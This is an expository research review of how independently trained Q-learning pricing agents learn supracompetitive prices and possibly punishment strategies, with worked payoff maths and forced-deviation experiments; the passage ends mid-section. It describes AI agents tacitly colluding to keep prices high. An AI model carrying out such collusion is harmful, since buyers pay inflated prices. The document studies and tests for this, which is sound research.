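# Learned punishment strategies among independently trained reinforcement learners, and how to test for them

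## The pricing game and the learners that play it

In algorithmic pricing, a computer program sets the price of a good. Some programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote. Others are reinforcement learners, which try out actions, receive a numerical reward after each one (here, profit), and gradually shift towards the actions that earned higher rewards. When researchers put two or more reinforcement learners into a simulated market, each setting prices for a different seller, the learners often settle on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices higher than self-interested sellers would set if they competed only once. Nobody instructs the learners to do this, and they cannot send each other messages.

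In the traditional picture of price-fixing, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes it, two merchants meet in secret and agree to charge more. US law has long banned such deals, but learning algorithms can reach high prices without one. The leading explanation is that each learner has acquired a punishment strategy. It keeps its price high while its rival does, and responds to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported learners that behave like this. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the same simulated market and found no punishment mechanism in it. Much of the dispute concerns this one small market and one simple kind of learner.

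### A single meeting

Two sellers offer similar products. Each names a price without seeing the other's, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Buyers choose between the first product, the second product and buying nothing. A standard formula from empirical economics, logit demand, gives the fraction of buyers who choose seller 1:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

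The 2 is the quality of the product, and the lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different buyers find the two products. If it were smaller, a slightly cheaper rival would take nearly all the customers. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share of buyers, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive price in this game is its Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of a seller's profit to zero shows that the margin must equal 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers the seller does not serve. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) report in *Artificial Collusion* that the solution is a price of 1.4729, with a profit of 0.2229 for each seller. At that price, each seller serves about 47 percent of buyers, and 6 percent buy nothing.

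The joint monopoly price is the one a single owner of both products would choose. The margin must now equal 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers whom neither seller serves. A seller acting alone counts every customer it takes from its rival as a gain, whereas a common owner gains nothing when a customer switches between its two products. The joint monopoly price is 1.9250 and earns each seller a profit of 0.3375, about 51 percent more than under competition. At this price, 27 percent of buyers buy from neither seller.

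Sellers who meet only once cannot hold that higher price. If one charges 1.925, the other maximizes its profit under the formula by charging about 1.66, which earns it roughly 0.41. The first seller would then want to cut its price too, and the cutting stops only when both charge 1.473.

The learners in the standard experiment choose from a finite list, so Calvano and colleagues replaced the continuous range of prices with a grid of 15 prices. The grid runs from 1.4277, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.9702, slightly above the monopoly price, in steps of about 0.039. Neither the competitive price nor the monopoly price is on the grid, and the nearest points to them are about 1.467 and 1.932.

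### The same sellers, period after period

Repetition changes the incentives because a seller that undercuts its rival today faces the same rival tomorrow, and the rival has seen the cut. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future profit matters. Profit t periods from now counts δ^t times as much as profit now. The standard experiment has δ = 0.95, so profit 20 periods ahead counts 36 percent as much, and a constant profit forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times one period's amount. With δ = 0, only the current period's profit would count.

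An agent can respond to a price cut only if it has some record of it. An agent's *state* is the information its choice can depend on. In the standard experiment, the state is the pair of prices that the agent and its rival charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. A policy assigns one price to each state. For example, it might assign 1.93 after both sellers charged 1.93, and a lower price after the rival charged 1.47.

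This memory is so short that two periods after a price cut, the state no longer includes the cut, and the agent can respond to it only through the prices that followed. One period is still enough for conditional rules such as a simple version of grim trigger (cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever) and win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate if both players made the same choice last period, otherwise defect). Remembering two periods instead of one would raise the number of states from 225 to 50,625.

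### Two prices instead of fifteen

Fifteen prices allow too many pairs of policies to list. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the number of pairs has 530 digits, so they also studied a version with only two prices, the monopoly price ("high") and the competitive price ("low"). This version has four states, 16 policies for each seller and 256 pairs, few enough for a computer to check every one. The table gives the profit of the seller whose choice is in the left-hand column.

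| | Rival charges high (1.925) | Rival charges low (1.473) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller charges high (1.925)** | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| **Seller charges low (1.473)** | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

R, S, T and P have their usual prisoner's dilemma meanings of reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, though here P is just the profit when both prices are low, whether or not either seller is punishing the other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. The low price earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 against a high-priced rival, and 0.2229 instead of 0.1180 against a low-priced one. It is therefore the better choice in a single meeting whatever the rival does, but two sellers who both choose it get 0.2229 each when they could have had 0.3375. Taking turns at undercutting would also earn them less than both keeping the high price, since T and S average only 0.2430.

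Undercutting raises a seller's profit by just 0.0304 for one period and costs the other seller 0.2195. The gain is small partly because the two-price game allows only one price cut, and it is very deep. On the 15-price grid, the best cut, to about 1.66, gains the seller more than twice as much.

In most social dilemmas, such as fishing from a shared lake, it is good for the players to be able to hold one another to the cooperative choice. In a market, sellers cooperate at the expense of buyers, who are not players in the game, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats markets as the standard case in which cooperation between AI systems is unwanted. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, warns that success could mean collusion that harms others.

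### Q-learning

The learner in the standard experiment is a Q-learning program, a type that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price, which in the 15-price game makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit that will follow if the agent charges price a in state s and chooses well from then on. After every period the program revises a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

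new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, ·) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest estimate in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and is 0.15 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment.

The two-price game gives an easy example. Calvano and colleagues fill the table at the start with the discounted profit an agent would earn if its rival priced at random. For the high price this is the average of R and S times 20, or 4.555, and for the low price it is the average of T and P times 20, or 5.908. Suppose both sellers charged high last period and both happen to charge high again. The agent earns 0.3375, and the next state is once more "both high", where the largest estimate is 5.908. The cell for charging high in that state becomes

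0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764.

The estimate has risen, but it is still well below 5.908, so the low price still looks better. If the rival had charged the low price in that period, the same cell would have gone to 4.731. Whether the rival cooperates or undercuts therefore changes a single update by only 0.033, which helps explain why these programs need so many periods to learn anything about each other.

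If the agent always charged the price with the highest estimate (the "greedy" choice), it might never find out that another price was better. So it explores: with probability ε it picks a price at random from the whole grid, and otherwise it makes the greedy choice. The probability falls over time according to

ε = exp(−βt),

where t is the number of periods so far and β sets the speed of the decline. This planned fall is exploration decay. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, which is very slow. Every choice is random at the start, about 67 percent of choices are after 100,000 periods, and fewer than 2 percent are after a million. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times on average at this setting.

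### What "independently trained" means

Each seller's program has its own table and updates it from its own profits. The state includes the rival's last price but not the rival's profit, table or intentions, and the programs exchange no messages. Computer scientists call this independent learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes each agent as treating the others as part of its environment, without trying to predict them.

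The two programs are co-trained, learning against each other in the same market over the same periods, so the word "independent" can mislead. Each learns about the effects of a price cut only from this particular rival, at whatever stage of learning the rival has reached.

Co-training also removes the mathematical guarantee that makes Q-learning attractive. A lone Q-learner that explores enough will eventually find the best possible policy if the rules of its environment stay fixed. With a second learner, the rules change, because each agent alters the others' environment when it updates its own policy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An estimate may be accurate when the program makes it and wrong 50,000 periods later, because the rival now responds differently. No theorem ensures that two such programs will settle on stable policies, or that those policies will be good replies to each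 other.

Researchers have to check both afterwards. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair of programs until neither program's greedy choice had changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods, and they repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. Each run produces a pair of frozen policies, the two lists of greedy prices with learning and exploration switched off. An investigator can read off the price each policy prescribes in all 225 states, including states that never arise in settled play, which no one studying a human cartel can do.

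### Two ways to score a high price

The usual measure of success is the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229)

It is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the joint monopoly profit. The collusion index applies the same idea to prices, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

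The profit gain and the collusion index agree only at 0 and 1. When both sellers charge the price exactly halfway between the benchmarks, the collusion index is 0.5 but the profit gain is 0.70 (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*). Profit rises quickly as prices leave the competitive level and flattens out near the monopoly price, so the first half of the price increase produces most of the extra profit.

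Confusing the scales can make similar results seem to disagree. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the later work, report an average collusion index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both charge that price have a profit gain of about 0.86, close to the average of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report. Comparing 0.668 directly with 0.85 would make the later result look weaker. The names add to the confusion because Eschenbaum and Meylahn use "Collusion Index" for the profit measure, as does *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022).

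Low profit gains also need careful interpretation, because sellers can only choose prices on a grid. Two sellers who both charge 1.505, the first grid price above the competitive level, have a profit gain of about 0.12, so a value of that size may reflect only where the grid points fall.

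## What counts as a punishment strategy

The profit gain and the collusion index measure how high prices are, but not what keeps them high. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor above the competitive level. Their prices are supracompetitive, but no firm is holding the others to them. Harrington therefore defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. Such a reward-punishment scheme requires that a firm's current price affect what its rivals charge later.

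No court enforces a scheme to keep prices high, so following it must be in each firm's own interest. The punishment must be severe enough that a firm earns more by keeping its price high than by undercutting the others and being punished. It must also be credible, meaning that the other firms find it worthwhile to carry out once a firm has undercut them.

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition to separate "genuine" from "spurious" collusion. Collusion is genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high price, and spurious when the programs keep their prices high only because they miss opportunities to earn more.

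### Trigger strategies and penal codes

Reward-punishment schemes come from the theory of repeated games. In 1971, James Friedman analysed grim trigger, in which sellers punish a deviation by returning permanently to the one-shot competitive price. The threat is credible because the competitive price is each seller's best reply when the other charges it too.

Dilip Abreu generalised this in 1988 with optimal penal codes, under which any departure starts a set punishment phase and a departure from the punishment restarts it. One form is the stick and carrot, a short spell of very low prices, perhaps below cost, followed by a return to the high price. A seller accepts the low prices because they lead back to high ones and refusing would restart the punishment.

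Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take two requirements from this tradition. The scheme's response to a departure from a prescribed path must make departing unprofitable, and carrying out that response must itself be optimal.

### Three rules with one period of memory

The table shows what three rules prescribe in the four states of the two-price game.

| Last period (own price, rival's price) | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
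| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | high | low |
| low, low | low | low | high |

Once either of two grim sellers charges the low price, both charge it in the next period, and they never see "high, high" again.

Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the seller's own last choice if it earned one of the two better payoffs (T or R) and switches if it earned one of the two worse ones (P or S). When both sellers use win-stay, lose-shift, an undercut leads to one period of low prices and then a return to high ones. If either seller refuses to charge low in that period, another low period follows, so the rule is a simple version of a stick-and-carrot strategy. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in its simplified market learned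 win-stay, lose-shift.

### How patient the sellers must be

Whether these rules deter undercutting depends on the discount factor δ. Suppose both sellers use grim trigger and both charged the high price last period. Staying high forever is worth R/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that undercutting does not pay if

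R > (1 − δ)T + δP, that is, if δ > (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, only two periods differ. The undercutter earns T and then P, where it would have earned R twice, so undercutting does not pay if

R + δR > T + δP, that is, if δ > (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.27.

A seller could also undercut again each time the high price returned, but that plan is profitable only if a single undercut is. Usui and Ueda (2021) derive the same two conditions in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*. They add that win-stay, lose-shift requires T + P < 2R, which holds here (0.5908 < 0.6750).

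Both thresholds are far below the δ of 0.95 in the standard experiment, but the punishments differ greatly in severity. At δ = 0.95, undercutting a grim seller reduces the value of future profits from 6.75 to 4.60. Undercutting a win-stay, lose-shift seller once leads to a net loss of only 0.08, about 1 percent of the total, which a program with rough estimates could easily miss.

The thresholds also depend on which price cuts are possible. If the undercutter could cut its price to the most profitable level, about 1.66, the thresholds would rise to about 0.39 for permanent punishment and 0.65 for a single period of competitive prices. They also rise if the rival explores randomly.

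A threshold shows when a rule is optimal, but a program may learn the rule even when it isn't. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim opponent, with payoffs that put the grim threshold at 0.4. At δ = 0.2 the learner should have defected every time, yet it learned grim trigger. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it could update its estimate of that choice only once per run. When the opponent made occasional mistakes that allowed cooperation to restart, the learner found the correct policy. A program can therefore learn a punishing rule, and face one, even when its partner's threat does not make cooperation worthwhile.

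### Why tit-for-tat drops out

Tit-for-tat also deters a first undercut in the two-price game when δ is above 0.21, but it doesn't return both sellers to the high price if an undercut happens. If both sellers use the rule and seller 1 undercuts once, seller 2 copies the low price in the next period while seller 1 copies seller 2's earlier high price. They then swap prices every period.

At δ = 0.95, retaliating earns seller 2 a stream of profits worth 4.92. If seller 2 instead ignored the undercut and charged the high price, seller 1 would copy it and both would stay high, which is worth 6.75 to seller 2. Retaliating is against seller 2's interest, so the threat is not credible.

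Usui and Ueda count a rule as a symmetric equilibrium only if it is the best reply to itself in all four states, including those reached only after a seller departs from the rule. Of the 16 possible rules, only three meet this condition over a range of discount factors (δ): grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, and always charging low. Tit-for-tat meets it only if the payoffs satisfy T + S = R + P and δ has one particular value. At δ = 0.95 in the two-price game, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to charge high in every state. Den Boer and colleagues checked all 256 pairs of rules, including those in which the sellers use different rules, and found the same three equilibria.

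A weaker standard would require only that neither seller gain by leaving the high price. Tit-for-tat would meet that standard, so it counts as a punishment strategy unless the definition also requires credible threats.

### Behaviour that resembles punishment

Settled play follows a path, which is either one pair of prices or a repeating cycle. States on the path are called on path, and states that arise only after a departure from it are called off path. A seller may lower its price off path because it is re-optimising or following a learned habit. If the price cut does not serve to deter the rival, it is a benign adaptation. "Benign" refers only to the mechanism behind the cut, and buyers may still be paying too much.

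A price cut that comes from re-optimising can look harsher than punishment. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.66. If the other cares only about current-period profit and expects the 1.66 to continue, it does best by cutting to about 1.55, only to win back customers. If the sellers keep re-optimising, they end up at the competitive price, which is what they would charge if they met only once, so a recovery to the high price needs some other explanation.

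Price matching also responds to a price cut with a price cut. It may make undercutting unprofitable, as tit-for-tat does, even if the program matches prices only as a routine response. After a single cut, two programs that copied each other's last price would keep swapping the high and low prices and never return to the original price path.

In an Edgeworth price cycle, sellers undercut each other step by step until the price reaches cost. Each then waits for the other to raise its price, and when one does, the undercutting begins again. An investigator who forced a price cut near the top of such a cycle would see prices fall and later recover, as they would have anyway. A test therefore has to compare prices after a forced cut with the prices that would have followed without it. Cycles of some kind are common in the standard experiment, where about 40 percent of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's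 pairs settled into one. Some people would consider the Edgeworth cycle itself collusive, since Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who modelled it in 1988 for sellers that take turns setting prices, described their model as a theory of tacit collusion.

Recovery can also be a property of the system as a whole. Two frozen policies assign exactly one next pair of prices to each of the 225 states, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating path. If every state leads to the same path, prices return to it after any disturbance. The set of states that lead to a given path is its basin of attraction.

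Sellers can still punish undercutting when the basin covers every state. For example, two win-stay, lose-shift sellers return to the high price from all four states within two periods, yet they deter undercutting.

### From a price pattern to a punishment strategy

The best-known evidence for learned punishment is a price pattern. An experimenter forces one program to cut its price, the rival's price falls, and both prices then recover. To conclude that the agents punish, one needs four premises:

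1. The response depends on a departure from the path.
2. The response makes departing unprofitable.
3. The high price would not last without the response.
4. Each agent carries the rule itself.

A departure can be a price increase as well as a cut. Harrington's example of a trigger rule punishes only prices below the agreed level, but Calvano and colleagues point out that grim trigger also punishes higher prices. They still find it puzzling that their programs learned to punish price increases. A response to a price increase could therefore be punishment, but it gives some reason to look for another explanation.

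*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can also learn reward-punishment schemes in which they ignore the rival's actions and punish themselves. Harrington's one-sentence definition doesn't specify who punishes, but his explanation gives that role to rivals, so Courthoud's programs fit the definition better than the explanation.

A pair of pricing rules can make one price cut unprofitable while leaving other departures profitable. Den Boer and colleagues construct such a pair for the two-price game. Seller 1 charges low only after it alone charged low, and seller 2 charges low only after seller 1 alone did. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to undercut, both charge low in the next period and then return to the high price. The undercut loses money whenever δ is above 0.27. Yet seller 2 could undercut in every period without any response from seller 1, earning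 0.3679 each time instead of 0.3375. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium, even though seller 2's rule deters the cut that the experimenter tried. A convincing test has to examine both sellers, and longer plans as well as single cuts.

The third premise is about what would happen without the response. A frozen policy no longer learns, so it would keep charging the high price. The premise makes sense only for a program that is still learning and trying alternatives. It might discover that undercutting had become profitable and lower its price. If it never tried the profitable cut, the high price could last with or without a threat. For this reason, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, following den Boer and colleagues, regard algorithms as neither tempted nor deterred and prefer to ask whether a policy is optimal against its partner.

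### Does each agent have to carry the rule?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat deterrence as a property of an individual agent. In their view, an agent that has learned to punish should still follow that rule with a new partner, and cooperation that exists only within the original pair is a convention rather than a strategy.

Equilibrium theory gives a reason to doubt this. A strategy is a best reply only to particular strategies of the other players, and Harrington defines collusion as the *common adoption* of a reward-punishment scheme, which is in a firm's interest only if it believes that the others have adopted it too. Consider two pairs of sellers playing grim trigger, one pair settled on a price of 1.93 and the other on 1.85. If the pairs swapped partners, each seller would treat its new partner's usual price as a deviation and charge the competitive price from then on. Cooperation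 would fail because the sellers had learned different price paths, even though all four punish deviations.

Part of the premise holds despite this objection. A punishing program must contain a conditional rule, and an investigator can look for that rule without a partner present. Harrington observes in an earlier draft of his paper that a program's strategy is written in the algorithm, whereas a human manager's strategy is hard to know. Whether the rule deters anyone still depends on the partner. Collusion in Harrington's sense therefore does not require a rule that works with unfamiliar partners. That stronger requirement matters for the separate claim that a program trained in one market would bring collusion to another.

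### Mechanism or outcome

Some researchers would not base a definition on the mechanism behind high prices. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by mistake* that the harm to consumers comes from supracompetitive prices, not from the policies that produce those prices or the learning algorithms that produce the policies. A buyer who pays 1.775 instead of 1.473 loses the same amount whether the sellers are threatening each other or have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more.

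Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, present this argument alongside Harrington's definition and adopt an outcome-based definition. They define algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed by humans to do so. They take this definition from a 2024 paper that Harrington co-wrote, but add that collusion "in the stricter legal or economic sense" depends on the mechanism. The terminology remains unsettled, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that the term covers at least three related phenomena.

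The outcome-based view is right about the harm, but the possible remedies depend on the mechanism. Abada and colleagues themselves found that seemingly collusive prices can result from insufficient exploration. Making the programs explore more could then lower prices without the need to detect or break a threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also distinguish between remedies, noting that an authority can monitor an outcome but can deter only an agent that carries a rule.

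Even proof of a punishment strategy would not settle legal liability in the United States. Harrington argues that collusion by autonomous pricing programs is lawful under current doctrine, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements to restrain competition, and courts have almost always looked for an overt act of communication as evidence of such an agreement.

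## Experiments in which learners answer a price cut with a price cut

Before 2020, researchers who simulated Q-learning sellers mostly measured how high prices went. Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies behind the prices, chiefly by waiting until the behavior of two programs had settled and then forcing one to cut its price for a single period. The rival usually responded by cutting its own price, and the forced cut lost money. Later experiments found similar responses among sellers that take turns and among sellers that cannot see each other's choices.

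### Where the programs settle

The high prices appeared across all the settings tested. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 values of β, the speed at which exploration fades, up to 0.00002. They ran 1,000 sessions for every combination, each with a new pair of programs. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole grid. Nearly every session ended in stable policies, after about 400,000 periods when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly. The average in the middle of the grid was 850,000 periods, or about 19 months at one price a minute.

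Most of the detailed results come from the main experiment, which used α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. Sessions at that setting ended in several ways. The last column of the table gives the share of sessions in which each policy was a best reply to the other in the states that arise once play has settled.

| Settled pattern | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Mutual best replies on path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
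| Both charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Each charges a different constant price | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Cycle of three or more periods | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |

The two sellers held one high price in only about a quarter of the sessions. In those sessions, the most common price was 1.78, and about 95 percent of prices lay between 1.66 and 1.93. The two-period cycles may be a by-product of the price grid, since a pair whose preferred price falls between two grid points can alternate between them. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the longer cycles reflect the difficulty of coordinating by trial and error.

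Prices were no lower where the programs optimized well. In the half of the sessions where the programs played best replies to each other on path, the average profit gain was 0.854, compared with 0.849 across all sessions. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a failure to optimize does not explain the high prices. They add that programs that optimized very badly would not last long in a real market and would be of little concern to an antitrust authority.

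### The forced price cut

The forced-deviation test starts from the prices that two agents have settled on, with both policies frozen. In period 1 the experimenters force one agent to charge a lower price, while the other follows its policy. From period 2 on, both agents follow their policies. If the pair had settled into a cycle of prices, Calvano and colleagues repeated the test from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

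In their main version, Calvano and colleagues force the agent to make the most profitable one-period cut, but they also tried every other cut on the grid. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price in period 2 by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The next table shows what happened to the agent that made the cut, with its period-2 prices calculated from the percentage changes they report.

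| Forced price in period 1 | Deviator's own price in period 2 | Change in its discounted profit | Share of cuts that did not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.43 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

The deviator raises its price in period 2 if its cut was deep and lowers it further if the cut was shallow. Either way, its price ends up close to its rival's. Both prices then rise, and in most cases they return to their pre-cut levels after five to seven periods. A forced cut lasting five periods produces a similar pattern.

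Under the demand formula, the cut loses money. Two sellers who both charge 1.78 earn about 0.322 each per period. The best one-period cut, to around 1.60, raises the deviator's profit to about 0.353, a gain of 0.031. If both then charge about 1.55, the deviator earns roughly 0.25, which is 0.07 less than it would have earned without the cut. The first period of low prices costs the deviator more than twice what it gained from the cut, and the slow recovery adds to the loss.

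The deviator's loss of 3 to 4 percent is a share of a total worth 20 periods' profit, so it equals 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit. In more than 95 percent of cases across all sessions, even the most profitable one-period price cut did not raise the deviator's total profit.

### Why the response is not grim trigger

Grim trigger would have kept prices low permanently after a price cut. Calvano and colleagues never observed it, and they think exploration explains why. While the agents are still learning, each sometimes picks a price at random, which looks like a deviation. Even after a million periods, one of the two departs from its greedy price about once every 29 periods. Agents using grim trigger would start a price war the first time this happened and stay in it until random exploration happened to take both of them out. Cooperation that forms while exploration continues has to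 survive these random deviations, so the agents learn to restart it.

Stick-and-carrot strategies are closer to what the learners do, because in both cases the punishment ends. But Calvano and colleagues note that the learners' price war is milder than it could be, with average prices staying well above the competitive level, and that prices return to a high level gradually rather than suddenly.

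The programs return to cooperation after almost any disturbance, including one that changes both prices at once. In 92 percent of sessions, the two frozen policies lead back to the settled prices from all 225 states. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, the return took 6 periods on average and 18 at most. The two sellers' prices first moved close together towards the low end of the grid, and then climbed.

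### The overshooting argument

When an experimenter forces one seller in a settled pair to make a small price cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in period 2. The seller that was pushed down by 0.04 therefore falls by about another 0.19. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and find it natural as part of a punishment. They reject the possibility that the pair is only a stable system drifting back to its resting point, because overshooting is hard to explain that way. A system that was simply recovering would move back up after the cut.

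They find a second reason in the deviator's own behaviour. When it regains control in period 2, the last price it has seen from its rival is still 1.78, yet it cuts its own price sharply. In their view, it must be anticipating the rival's response, since it would otherwise have no reason to go lower. Two win-stay, lose-shift sellers behave the same way in the two-price game, where both charge the low price after one of them undercuts.

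Overshooting rules out a smooth return but not every mechanical one, because a policy is a table of 225 separately learned prices, and neighbouring entries can differ widely.

Calvano and colleagues also found that, across their grid of α and β, the rival cut its price by a larger percentage in settings where the profit gain was higher. The correlation was 0.76, which they take as a further sign of genuine collusion. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. In their figures, the rival's period-2 price is between about 1.5 and 1.6 from almost every starting price, so a higher starting price produces a larger percentage cut.

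### More sellers and less stable markets

The average profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Some of the fall occurs because the tables grow from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to about 0.75. The price wars after a forced cut were generally longer and harsher than with two sellers.

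Cost differences between the sellers mattered less than economists usually expect. The profit gain was still 0.71 when one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.25. Random changes in demand, which the programs could not observe before choosing their prices, lowered the profit gain to between 0.70 and 0.80.

The hardest case was a market that another seller entered and left at random. The profit gain dropped below 0.60, the learners' strategies were mutual best replies on path in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and the responses to a forced cut were so mild that a sizable fraction of cuts were profitable. Prices still stayed far above the competitive level, so deterrence cannot be the whole explanation for them.

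### The same test in 1,024 new pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test in 2026 with their own code. They trained 1,024 pairs on the same 15-price grid with a somewhat different procedure. Each pair trained for exactly two million periods, and every 10,000 periods the market restarted from random prices.

The rival's price fell after the forced cut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The average fall was 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775, or about 17 percent, somewhat deeper than in the original experiment. Both prices returned to the pair's earlier price or cycle in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut did not pay in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in profit in the first period and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs without restarts until their policies were stable, as in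 the original experiment, and all five showed the pattern.

Q-learning pairs in this market therefore reliably show this price pattern. After a one-period cut, a co-trained pair lowers its prices and then returns to its earlier ones, and the cut loses money in more than nine cases out of ten. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept these results but dispute, based on other tests, that the pattern amounts to a punishment strategy.

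### Sellers that take turns

Competing programs in a real market are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore used Maskin and Tirole's model, in which two sellers take turns setting prices and each price lasts two periods. A seller that undercuts its rival faces the rival's old price for one period, then whatever price the rival chooses in response.

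This market is simpler than the one with logit demand, and competition in it is harsher. The two products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller serves every buyer. Demand is 1 minus the lowest price, and the sellers choose from seven prices between 0 and 1. If both charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. A seller that cuts its price to one third takes the whole market and earns 0.222 per period until its rival moves. The cut raises its profit by 78 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the best cut from a price of 1.78 in the logit market.

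Each agent sees only its rival's current price and needs no memory of its own past price. It has seven states and a table of 49 cells. Klein ran 1,000 pairs for 500,000 periods each, with a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.95, and exploration that had almost stopped by the halfway point.

Klein counts a run as a collusive equilibrium if each seller's policy is a best reply to the other's and profits exceed what the sellers would earn in the most competitive Edgeworth cycle, about 0.061 each. To test for best replies, Klein computed the optimal policy against the rival's frozen policy, so the check covers plans lasting many periods as well as single price cuts. Of the 1,000 runs, 667 qualified, and 241 of those reached the joint monopoly profit.

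Klein then forced a price cut in the 241 monopoly-level runs. Prices spiralled downwards for several periods, the deviator lost money overall, and prices returned to the monopoly level. The loss was certain in advance, because no deviation can be profitable when both policies are best replies, but the test also shows how the rival's response removes the gain from the price cut.

In each of the 241 runs, the price jumped straight back to the monopoly level after a few low-priced periods. The jumps came at different times, so the recovery looks gradual when averaged over the runs, as it does in Calvano and colleagues' averages. In *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, Siegieda, working in Klein's framework, argues more broadly that average prices and profits hide the variety of prices, cycles and collusive regimes that separate runs reach.

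The collusive equilibria nearly disappeared when Klein raised the number of prices from 7 to 25. Most pairs then settled into Edgeworth cycles. In each pair, the same seller always made the costly jump back to a high price, and the other profited from it. Average profits remained above the competitive benchmark, but usually only the seller that earned more was playing a best reply. The published version, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), therefore limits the finding of collusive equilibria to markets with few possible prices.

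### Sellers that see only the market price

In the original experiment, each program sees exactly what its rival charged. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) removes that information, using a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price equals a demand level minus their total output. The demand level is 290 or 310, with equal probability in every period. Each seller would produce 100 under one-shot competition and 75 under joint monopoly.

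The sellers see the resulting price but not each other's output. Suppose a seller produces 85 and the price is 120. Its rival may have produced 85 in a period of weak demand, or 105 in a period of strong demand. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way. The programs remember only the last market price, so each has 37 states.

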